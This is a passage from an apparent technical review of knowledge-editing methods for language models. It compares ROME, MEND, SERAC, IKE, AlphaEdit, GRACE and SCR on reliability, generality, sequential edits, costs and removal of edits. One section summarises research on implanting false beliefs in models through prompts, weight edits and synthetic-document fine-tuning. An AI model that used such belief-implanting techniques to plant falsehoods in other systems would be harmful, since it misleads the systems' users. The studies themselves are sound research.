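| Plain prompt | The right edit, in the prompt | The edit only |

The test supplies the edit with every question, so IKE and the plain prompt probably score higher on the edited fact, and lower on everything else, than they would if they had to search for the relevant edit first. SERAC only has to decide whether its one stored edit applies.

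Access to similar examples probably matters more. VLKEB trained KE, MEND and SERAC on 5,000 edits built the same way as the test edits, and drew IKE's 32 demonstrations from the same set. Fine-tuning trained only on the edit itself, for 10 to 30 steps. MEND's lead over fine-tuning in image locality therefore reflects both its method and its training data, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

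The CounterFact results allow a fairer comparison between ROME and the plain prompt, since neither uses the dataset's training records. ROME is clearly better, scoring 99.6% against 91.0% on paraphrases and 78.5% against 37.9% on neighborhood prompts. IKE scores nearly as well as ROME, but only by choosing similar demonstrations from thousands of CounterFact training records. For someone with one correction and no collection of similar edits, ROME's result is therefore more relevant than IKE's, at least for GPT-J and facts of this kind.

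MEND may have been at a disadvantage in the same table. Zheng and colleagues ran it with Meng and colleagues' code, and it seems to have been trained on Wikipedia passages rather than on CounterFact, given its paraphrase score of 53.4%. Training on CounterFact might have raised that score considerably, as it did on GPT-2 XL, but on that model it also greatly lowered the neighborhood score.

Even training data from the same benchmark may be too narrow. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on one field of UniEdit at a time and tested it on the others, using GPT-2 XL. Its generality was well below what it had reached when trained on all the fields. Training on one field still improved results in related fields, as chemistry did for biology. A company that edits facts about its own products would probably need to train SERAC on examples of such edits to match the published scores, whereas fine-tuning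 and ROME would need only the corrections.

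## Whether the model uses the new fact when it answers freely or reasons

Many of the near-perfect reliability scores in single editing come from teacher forcing, where the model gets the correct preceding tokens at every step. If the new answer $y_e$ has $n$ tokens, an edit scores

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_v\ p_{\theta_e}(v \mid x_e, y_{e,1}, \dots, y_{e,t-1}) = y_{e,t}\}$$

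Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and that each name is one token. In this invented case the edit has failed, and the model starts its answer with "Albert":

| Token | What the model reads | Its prediction | Correct token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Albert | Wilhelm | 0 |
| 2 | The question and "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
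| 3 | The question and "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

The score is two thirds, although a user would have read something like "Albert Einstein". The last name is easy to guess after "Wilhelm Conrad", even without knowing about the prize. In free generation, "Albert" becomes part of the model's input, and the rest of the answer follows from that mistake.

Even an unedited model therefore gets credit under teacher forcing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 1,000 zsRE edits. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% when it had to write the exact answer on its own.

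### How much realistic scoring lowers the results

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how far such scoring inflates the results of single editing. They built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets. Its edits are true answers, unlike CounterFact's, and the researchers tested only questions that the unedited model had gotten wrong. They applied six methods to three models (five methods to one of them), one edit at a time, and scored every edit in two ways:

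| | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | Instructions and the question |
| Preceding answer tokens | The correct ones | The model's own |
| End of the answer | Cut at the length of the correct answer | Wherever the model stops |
| Marking | Share of matching tokens | Another language model judges the answer right or wrong |

The averages over all methods and models, in percent, were:

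| Dataset | Reliability, usual | Reliability, realistic | Generality, usual | Generality, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Reliability fell by 41 to 57 percentage points on all three datasets, so the scoring explains much more of the drop than the new questions do.

Methods differ widely in ways the averages don't show. On Llama-3-8b with QAEdit, ROME's reliability fell from 98.7% to 69.1% and FT-M's from 100% to 56.0%, while WISE's fell from 91.0% to 12.1% and GRACE's from 99.9% to 1.8%. The study's headline average success rate, 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, rises to 52% when WISE and GRACE are excluded.

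To find out which change mattered most, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the scoring separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Put in order, their results show what each step toward realistic scoring costs in reliability (%):

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| With instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
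| And the model's own preceding tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| And a judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| And no fixed length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Dropping teacher forcing lowered the scores of the first four methods by 8 to 25 points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered them by more, 17 to 37 points. For FT-M, the difference was even larger when the prompt contained no instructions. Its reliability stayed at 100% when the model read its own tokens, but fell to 20.2% once the model could also keep writing.

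After giving the correct answer, the models continued in different ways. One answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name over and over. Another wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" and then contradicted itself with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The first example shows that the model has the fact but doesn't stop after giving it, so part of the drop comes from the failure to stop. The usual editing losses train the model to produce the tokens of the new answer, but not to stop after them unless the training text includes an end marker. Training on that marker might recover some of the lost points with little extra effort.

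GRACE has a different problem. Instructions in front of the question probably move the prompt's hidden state outside the stored entry's radius, so the entry doesn't apply. Because the unedited model had failed all these questions, GRACE's reliability would then be near zero, which is what the researchers found. The 41.2% in the second row is also consistent with this explanation, because teacher forcing gives unedited models scores of about that size.

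The study left out IKE and other methods that put the edit in the prompt, and it acknowledges that such methods may do better at question answering.

### Single edits on a model that reasons first

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, before it answers. Ren and colleagues tested single edits on one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 zsRE facts and free generation. A larger language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the new one, and it agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The researchers also tested ordinary models that answer at once. In percent, reliability comes first in each cell and generality second:

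| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| ROME | 36 / 42 | 80 / 71 | 57 / 52 | 68 / 45 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 / 24 | 83 / 51 | 38 / 30 | not given |
| MEND | 36 / 42 | 18 / 26 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| WISE | 8 / 5 | 3 / 1 | 31 / 30 | 5 / 4 |
| GRACE | 31 / 3 | not given | 48 / 4 | 58 / 2 |
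| SCR | 85 / 84 | not given | 70 / 70 | 49 / 58 |

ROME and AlphaEdit work about twice as often on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as on the reasoning model, a Llama-family model of the same size. ROME's 80% in free generation is close to the 82% that Yang and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8b with zsRE, using a different judge.

Other figures are less certain. With only 100 facts, the gap between 36% and 42% could easily be due to chance. AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on its settings. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the weight of one penalty from 1 to 10 cut its single-edit reliability from 87% to 65%. MEND's near-zero scores on the two larger models may be due to poorly trained editors.

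SCR, which retrieves a stored sentence and puts it in the prompt, did best by far on the reasoning model. On Qwen3-14B, ROME was more reliable, scoring 68% to SCR's 49%. SCR's score is puzzling because it reached 85% on the same model when its memory held the whole dataset, which should make the right fact harder to find. The comparison needs repeating, ideally by a team without SCR's inventors.

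### How a chain of thought loses the edit

Weight edits are usually optimized to make the new answer likely immediately after the question. An ordinary model answers at that point, but a reasoning model starts by writing out its thoughts, and each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The edit may therefore change the first thought but not the final answer.

One edit moved the star Tau Herculis to an invented constellation, Hornax. When asked for the constellation, the edited model began with "Hornax". It then wrote that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, decided that it must be the name of the star, and answered "Hercules". The edit had changed one association but left the others in place, including the link between the star's name and Hercules. Once the old constellation appeared in the chain of thought, the model's own text supported the old answer.

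Extra reasoning doesn't always bring back the old answer. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model wrote "Dagobert? Wait, no", misidentified Eteocles as a king of the Franks and settled on Clovis I. The correct answer is Oedipus, Eteocles's father in Greek myth. In another case, the model drifted from a question about Kanye West's child to a character in a film.

These are selected cases, and Ren and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurs. Some of the edits were absurd, as in CounterFact. One made Darius III of Persia the spouse of the mythical Greek king Atreus, and the model concluded after some checking that no record of such a marriage existed. A model that checks its initial answer ought to reject that edit.

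SCR avoids much of this because the sentence stating the new fact stays in the prompt while the model reasons. If the reasoning starts to cast doubt on the fact, the model can still use that sentence and the instruction to answer from it. An edit to the weights doesn't put the fact in the prompt.

Not every external memory shares SCR's advantage. GRACE also keeps edits outside the weights, but its generality was the same as the unedited model's on the reasoning model, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. On the reasoning model, even its reliability was lower than that of ROME, MEND and AlphaEdit. GRACE stores an adjusted hidden state that applies to one narrow region of prompts, whereas SCR stores a sentence that the model can read and reason from. SCR's advantage is therefore evidence for finding the right fact and putting it in the prompt as readable text.

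GRACE does protect other answers. Ren and colleagues measured locality as the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, which was only 15.5% for the unedited reasoning model. It stayed at 15.5% with GRACE and SCR but fell to 13.5% with AlphaEdit, 10.5% with MEND and 3.0% with ROME. A stricter check compared the exact wording of the answers before and after one edit. GRACE left all of them unchanged, while SCR left 65% unchanged, AlphaEdit 21% and ROME 3%. Much of the rewording under SCR was probably harmless, since the share of correct answers barely changed.

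### Questions that follow from the edit

A model can repeat an edit perfectly and still answer as if nothing else had changed. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test this. If Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for instance, he is also Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The benchmark has six kinds of test, shown here with invented examples, most of them for an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister:

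| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | What office does Boris Johnson hold? |
| A further fact about the new answer | Where was the UK's prime minister born? |
| A question that leads to the edited subject | Who is prime minister of the country whose capital is London? |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Britain's prime minister? |
| Other correct answers to the same question | After the model learns of a new sibling, does it still name the others? |
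| Other facts about the subject | What is the capital of the UK? |

The first four tests require changed or newly inferred answers, and the last two check that the edit hasn't removed anything. Cohen and colleagues compared MEND, ROME and MEMIT with a simple form of in-context editing that put the new fact before the question. In-context editing scored best overall. As in the IKE tests, the prompt always contained the relevant edit.

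Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together. If an edit changes who the model names as British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. They found that models edited by existing methods could recall the new facts but failed on most of the chained questions.

One possible cause is that ROME's edit takes effect when the model reads the last token of the subject, here "UK". A question about the prime minister of the country whose capital is London does not mention the UK. The model has to work out the country internally, possibly in layers after the one that ROME changed, so the edit may have no effect.

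Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in an external memory and breaks the question into steps. At each step, the model gives an answer, retrieves the most similar edit and switches to the edit's answer if the two contradict each other. MeLLo did far better than the weight-changing methods. Because it searches the memory at every step, it can also combine several edits, which SERAC and SCR can't do when they pass on only one.

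In VLKEB, a benchmark for editing how models identify what is in a picture, the portability questions add one reasoning step. After an edit that changes the model's answer for a photo from Wichita Falls to Fort Smith, a question could ask which state the city in the photo is in. Models edited with IKE answered between 44% and 65% of the one-hop questions correctly, depending on the model, and those edited with MEND answered between 29% and 40%. Both methods had reliability scores of at least 98%, so most of the failures happened after the edit itself had worked.

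VLKEB then stored the intermediate fact, such as that Fort Smith is in Arkansas, as a second edit. SERAC's portability improved, but only because it retrieved an entry that already contained the answer, not because it connected the city in the photo with the state. Storing more answers can therefore raise a memory's portability score, and may be useful in practice, but a memory can't list every consequence of an edit in advance.

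Ren and colleagues' single-edit results on zsRE fit the same pattern. On the reasoning model, portability was 42% with SCR, 18% with ROME, 15% with MEND, 9% with AlphaEdit and 4% with no edit. On Llama-2-13B it was 48% with SCR, and no weight-changing method exceeded 11%. ROME had twice the portability on the reasoning model that it had on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (18% against 9%), even though its edits failed more often on the reasoning model. Writing out the intermediate steps may help a model apply a new fact when the edit succeeds, but the sample is small and the difference could be due to chance.

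### Does the model believe the new fact?

Gu and colleagues suspected that many edits teach a model to produce certain words without replacing what it had stored. They applied 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B and then gave the model a multiple-choice question with its original answer and the new answer as options, asking it to choose from its own memory. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer freely but doesn't choose it from the list. The scores, in percent, include UltraEdit, a newer method that changes the weights without training an editor:

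| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, RLEdit and UltraEdit barely increased how often the model chose the new answer. When "uncertain" was also an option, models edited with either method chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did, and chose "uncertain" much more often. AlphaEdit did about as well on multiple choice as in free generation, so changing the weights doesn't always lead to surface compliance.

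The test may not measure belief well, though. The unedited model chose the new answer a third of the time, even though it had given a different answer when asked directly, so models evidently give conflicting answers in the two formats even without editing. The 1,000 accumulated edits may also have damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions, so testing single edits could give a different result.

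Gu and colleagues excluded memory-based methods because they were studying changes to the weights, but one of their conditions comes close to a memory-based edit. When given a passage supporting the new answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than the AlphaEdit model did without a passage. Text in the prompt could also largely override the edit in the weights. When given a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only about 6% of the time.

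Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested belief more broadly. They asked whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it defends the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact in the same way as true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, with three methods:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.
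- For weight editing, they split a detailed story about the claim into single-sentence facts and made each one an AlphaEdit edit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook pages and other texts that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test whether models used it, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment budget, where the oven temperature matters only indirectly. Models given the prompt and models trained on documents both used most of the claims in these tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, but it had to encode a whole story through many edits, so the result doesn't show how well it implants a single fact.

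Slocum and colleagues challenged models by telling them that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does.

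Longer reasoning didn't undo these trained beliefs either. The researchers trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six false claims and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. Weight changes can therefore survive a chain of thought, although those made by ROME and AlphaEdit often didn't in Ren and colleagues' tests. The trained beliefs probably lasted because the documents also taught the surrounding facts, so less of what the model had learned contradicted the claim. Slocum and colleagues compared the documents with simple rewordings of the story and found that the variety of the texts was a main source of the wider effect. However, the two teams used different models and claims, and nobody has run both methods through the same test.

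The evidence from hidden states is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones, and it usually labeled the implanted claims as true, whether they had been implanted by prompting or by document training. In a harder test, they looked for any consistent difference between implanted and true statements and found one for most claims. The only exceptions were the most plausible claims implanted by document training.

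In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) read hidden states differently, by translating them into the words they make likely. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B had a false fact in its system prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" became prominent. This suggests that the model went along with the fact while representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues' first classifier gave the opposite result, but they used a larger model and the most persuasive of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger only stated the fact.

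Sutradhar and Roger define belief as behaving as if a fact were true, and they don't count an answer that names the prompt as the source. By that standard, the ordinary model believed only 9% of false facts on simple questions, because it nearly always said where a fact had come from. They trained it on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. The trained model believed 86% of new facts placed there, but it gave them up more easily when challenged than a model trained on documents about one particular fact.

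### Using a fact without believing it

Someone who only wants correct answers can object that these tests set the wrong standard, because a corrected model only needs to use the new fact when it matters, which it can do without believing it. Slocum and colleagues' results support this, since their prompted models wrote code and made estimates with facts that they later gave up in debate. Those facts were also all false. A model that drops a false claim when someone points out the contradictions is reasoning well, and the same behavior might do little harm when the correction is true.

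Whether naming the source is a fault also depends on the purpose. Sutradhar and Roger want to test how models behave when they take a false situation to be real, so a model that mentions its prompt spoils the test. In an ordinary correction, telling the user that the answer comes from a supplied update is useful, because the user can check it. Their trained models were worst at hiding the source for events after the model's training ended. Many real corrections concern such events, and the model is right to attribute them to the text it was given.

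The objection has limits. Users do ask "Are you sure?", and a model that then goes back to naming last year's prime minister hasn't been usefully corrected. Old documents in the same prompt can also bring back the old answer. A memory-based method can supply the correction again on every turn and tell the model to prefer it. A parameter-update method relies only on what it changed in the weights, so the depth of that change matters even to someone who doesn't care what the model believes.

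## What changes with many edits, and what each method costs

A model in regular use has to keep its old corrections while receiving new ones, and many near-perfect single-editing scores drop under those conditions. *VLKEB* tests this by making other edits between an edit and the questions about it. Fine-tuning, SERAC and MEND all had high reliability on this benchmark in single editing, but each had a different problem once edits accumulated.

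With fine-tuning, each new round of training changed weights that earlier edits depended on, so the reliability and generality of those edits fell as more edits were added. After about ten later edits, portability, which measures how well a model answers related questions, was below the unedited models' average of 36.8%.

SERAC kept every edit because it stores them as text in its memory. Its reliability stayed level because the edited question matches a stored question word for word, which makes it easy to find. As the memory filled up, the classifier more often picked the wrong edit for reworded questions, which have no exact match.

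MEND's outputs turned into "NaN" ("not a number", which marks an invalid result) after 50 edits on BLIP2-OPT, about 20 on LLaVA-1.5 and about 14 on MiniGPT-4. MEND's editor no longer fits the weights once earlier edits have changed them, and each badly fitted edit probably makes the next one worse.

### Many edits at once

MEND copes much better when all the edits arrive together. It computes each weight change from the original model and adds up the results, so the editor never has to work on changed weights. The changes can still interfere with each other. In the original MEND tests, on BART-base with zsRE, edit success fell gradually, while the older method ENN failed much sooner:

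| Edits at once | MEND | ENN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Accuracy on other questions dropped by at most 1.2 percentage points with either method. But the conditions were favorable, because the researchers trained the editors for the same number of simultaneous edits as in the test.

In a later, harder test on T5-large, Mitchell and colleagues trained editors on one or ten edits at a time and tested them on up to 75. At 75 edits, the share of unrelated answers that MEND changed was larger than the share of in-scope questions it got right. Training on ten edits instead of one didn't reliably help. SERAC's score, edit success minus drawdown, was almost the same at 75 edits as at one.

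SERAC also gives the same result whether a user adds edits all at once or one by one, because the memory ends up with the same entries. Still, 75 edits is a small number, and in the earlier test with 1,024 CounterFact edits, SERAC changed almost half of the unrelated answers. The unfamiliar dataset may explain more of that than the number of edits does.

### More than a thousand edits in a row

Ren and colleagues made zsRE edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the answers in free generation. The last column covers the full dataset of more than 1,000 edits. Reliability, in percent, was:

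| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods are within four points of each other after one edit, so a single-edit test is almost no help in predicting how they perform after many edits. Even a test of 500 edits can be too short, because MEMIT looks nearly as durable as AlphaEdit at that point but has failed completely by 1,000.

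The other scores for the full dataset were:

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Locality here is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly, so AlphaEdit's 8.4% means that the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers, not that 92% of its answers changed. A stricter check, which measures how many unrelated answers keep their exact wording, does show widespread changes. With AlphaEdit, 21% of these answers were unchanged after one edit but only 1.3% after all the edits. With SCR, the share fell from 65% to 46%, and GRACE again changed nothing.

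The zeros for ROME and MEND mean that the model could no longer answer even unrelated questions. Before editing, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 53.5% accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to 50.7% after ten ROME edits and to zero after 100. With MEND, it fell to zero within ten edits, but with AlphaEdit it was still 53.1% after 100.

Tuning a method on single edits can also lead to settings that work less well over many edits. On Llama 3.1, the stronger penalty lowered AlphaEdit's reliability on single edits but raised its reliability after the full sequence from 37% to 67%. The ranking of methods can also reverse. On Llama-2-13B, AdaLoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, scored 59% on single edits to AlphaEdit's 38%, but 0% to AlphaEdit's 28% after the full sequence.

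How well AlphaEdit's edits last also depends on the model and the facts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, reliability after the full sequence of edits was close to zero with both settings. On counterfactual Wikidata edits to Llama 3.1, reliability was 30.5%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30.2% to 1.3%.

Text memories also become less reliable as facts are added, but slowly. SCR's reliability on Llama 3.1 fell from 97% with ten stored facts to 84% with the full dataset. Part of this drop comes from the search. When Ren and colleagues enlarged the memory from 100 facts to 1,000, reliability fell from 95% to 86% with three candidates retrieved per question. Retrieving five candidates raised the 86% to 91%, so better search can recover some of the loss, though it can't repair a model whose weights have already collapsed.

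### Why small changes might add up

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation based on what they call dimensional collapse. A layer's outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They argue that an edit that looks small overall can still be very large compared with the normal variation in a direction where the outputs hardly vary.

To measure this, they collect the layer's outputs for $n$ inputs and find a set of perpendicular directions in which those outputs vary. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of the outputs along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

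$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and an edit shifts the output by 0.01 in each of two directions. In a strong direction with $\sigma_k = 500$, $R_k$ is 0.002, so the shift is negligible. In a weak direction with $\sigma_k = 0.1$, $R_k$ is 10, so the shift is ten times the normal size of the signal. Real layers are far more uneven. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest.

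If every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, the shifts add up, and $T$ similar edits produce about $T$ times the relative change of one. This is a worst case, since opposing shifts would partly cancel. The estimate also assumes that the directions stay fixed, but Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones drift quickly as edits accumulate, which they think makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts.

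They then compared $R_k$ with the scores at successive stages of an editing run. Higher $R_k$ went with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence of causation, because the total weight change and the number of forgotten edits both tend to grow over a run.

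A high $R_k$ doesn't by itself predict that a model will fail or show which editing methods will last. After one edit to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had each raised $R_k$ above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 10, with an average of about 332 for all three. The model still worked, and AlphaEdit lasted through far more edits than ROME.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a large $R_k$ signals a risk but doesn't directly imply a failure, and that weak directions need not carry important information. They call the theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory" and say their results don't rule out better forms of weight editing.

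### Evidence that edits to the weights can last

Fang and colleagues report much better results for AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and on Llama 3 8B the scores afterward were:

| Method | CounterFact: efficacy (%) | CounterFact: paraphrases (%) | CounterFact: neighborhood score (%) | zsRE: efficacy (%) | zsRE: paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
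| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tasks near their original level through 3,000 edits. Besides protecting the model's original knowledge, it penalizes changes to the values stored by earlier edits, which helps explain why it forgets less than ROME.

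Two differences probably account for much of the gap between these results and Ren and colleagues'. AlphaEdit applied its edits in batches of 100, so it updated the weights only 20 times, whereas Ren and colleagues updated them more than 1,000 times. The scoring was also more lenient, since the unedited model already scored 37.0% on zsRE, compared with 2.7% for a similar model in Ren and colleagues' free-generation test. Someone who can wait and apply corrections in batches may still get results closer to AlphaEdit's.

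Fang and colleagues also compared AlphaEdit with three methods that keep edits outside the original weights: SERAC, GRACE and MELO. AlphaEdit had the highest efficacy and generality on every model and dataset, but not always the highest specificity or fluency. Its efficacy on GPT-J with CounterFact was 99.75%, the same as in the 2,000-edit test, so this comparison almost certainly used the same edits and batches.

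This is weaker evidence against text memories than it might seem. Ren and colleagues also found AlphaEdit far ahead of GRACE on generality, at 55.5% against 2.7%. Fang and colleagues didn't test SCR, which beat AlphaEdit in Ren and colleagues' tests. SERAC's result is harder to interpret because its scores depend so much on the edits it trains on.

Two other weight-changing methods described earlier also held up over long sequences, RLEdit after 1,000 edits and LocFT-BF after 3,000.

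*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted weight editing to long passages of text. AlphaEdit blocks changes in the directions that original knowledge uses and only discourages changes to earlier edits. ManiEdit roughly reverses this by discouraging changes in the directions that original knowledge uses most and trying to keep new edits out of the directions that earlier edits used. After 500 sequential edits, the model stayed within 1% to 2% of its original scores on most of six general tasks, while every competing method collapsed within 100 to 200 edits.

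However, keeping directions free for old edits only works for a limited number of edits, because a weight matrix has a fixed number of input dimensions and every edit with a new key uses up at least one. A passage of text can use several. ManiEdit's results are for passages, so they don't show how it compares with SERAC or SCR on thousands of single facts.

A hybrid can store each fact in both places. Ren and colleagues combined weight editing with SCR's retrieval, so that the edited model also received the relevant sentence:

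| Method, full zsRE dataset | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| AlphaEdit with SCR | 81.9 | 72.2 | 13.4 | 26.8 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.5 | 46.4 |

Adding retrieval to AlphaEdit improved every measure, but the combination still did worse than SCR on an unedited model, especially in portability. Retrieval could not restore accuracy after 100 edits with ROME or 500 with MEMIT, because the edited models could no longer use the retrieved sentence. In this test, changing the weights took extra computation and was no more accurate than retrieval alone.

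### Time per edit and per question

Ren and colleagues found that edits take longer as the form they are stored in becomes less readable, from text to hidden states to weights. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per edit, while adding a sentence to SCR's memory took almost no time. But answering was slower with SCR, taking 1.75 seconds when its memory held 1,000 facts, compared with 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit.

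For 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit therefore needs almost four hours of computing in advance. SCR searches its memory for every question, whatever the subject, and this extra time adds up to the same amount after about 15,000 questions. A busy service would pass that number quickly, but SCR would take less computing time for a model with few users and frequent corrections.

Ren and colleagues conclude that no method is fast both to edit and to run. But they didn't test SERAC, which comes close. Mitchell and colleagues measured its time and memory use with ten edits stored:

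| Task | Base model | SERAC, out of scope | SERAC, in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 87 ms, 2.96 GB | 92 ms, 3.47 GB | 31 ms, 3.46 GB |
| Fact-checking | 7 ms, 0.44 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB |
| Chatbot opinions | 182 ms, 0.38 GB | 183 ms, 1.00 GB | 185 ms, 1.01 GB |

In question answering, SERAC was faster than the base model on in-scope questions because a small T5 model generated those answers, but using that small model also limits the knowledge available to SERAC. Fact-checking took longer because it used the slower cross-attention classifier, and that delay would grow as the memory grew. These timings exclude the training SERAC needs before its first edit.

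IKE needs no training, but its demonstrations add hundreds of tokens to every prompt. SCR adds only the candidate facts and one sentence, but it calls the model an extra time to choose among those facts.

### Storage, access and removal

Storage is rarely a good reason to avoid a text memory. A SERAC edit takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million would take about 3 gigabytes. Most of SERAC's extra memory goes to its two networks, which stay the same size as edits accumulate. SCR also used the same amount of graphics memory with 100 facts as with 1,000. Fang and colleagues excuse AlphaEdit's lower specificity on the grounds that memory-based methods use storage to preserve knowledge, but the amount of storage is small. Finding the right entry is a more serious problem with a large memory.

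The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet can use SERAC, IKE or SCR, but it usually can't change the weights or use GRACE, which requires changing the hidden states.

A user can remove an edit from a text memory by deleting a line of text, but an edited fact can change again. If a user adds a new prime minister without deleting the old one, the memory contains two entries for the same question, and a classifier that compares meanings may pick either.

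An edit in external memory can be undone by deleting its entry, but an edit in the weights has no entry to delete. Restoring a copy of the model saved before the edit removes it, but also removes all later edits, which then have to be made again. Subtracting the stored weight change removes the edit exactly if it was the only one, or if all the changes were computed from the original model, as in MEND's simultaneous edits. When edits are made one after another, later changes are computed with the unwanted edit in place, so subtracting it may disturb them. Another option is to edit the old answer back in, which adds one more change to the weights.

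The main costs compare as follows:

| Method | Before the first edit | Each edit | Each question | Removing an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | Several training steps | No delay | Restore saved weights |
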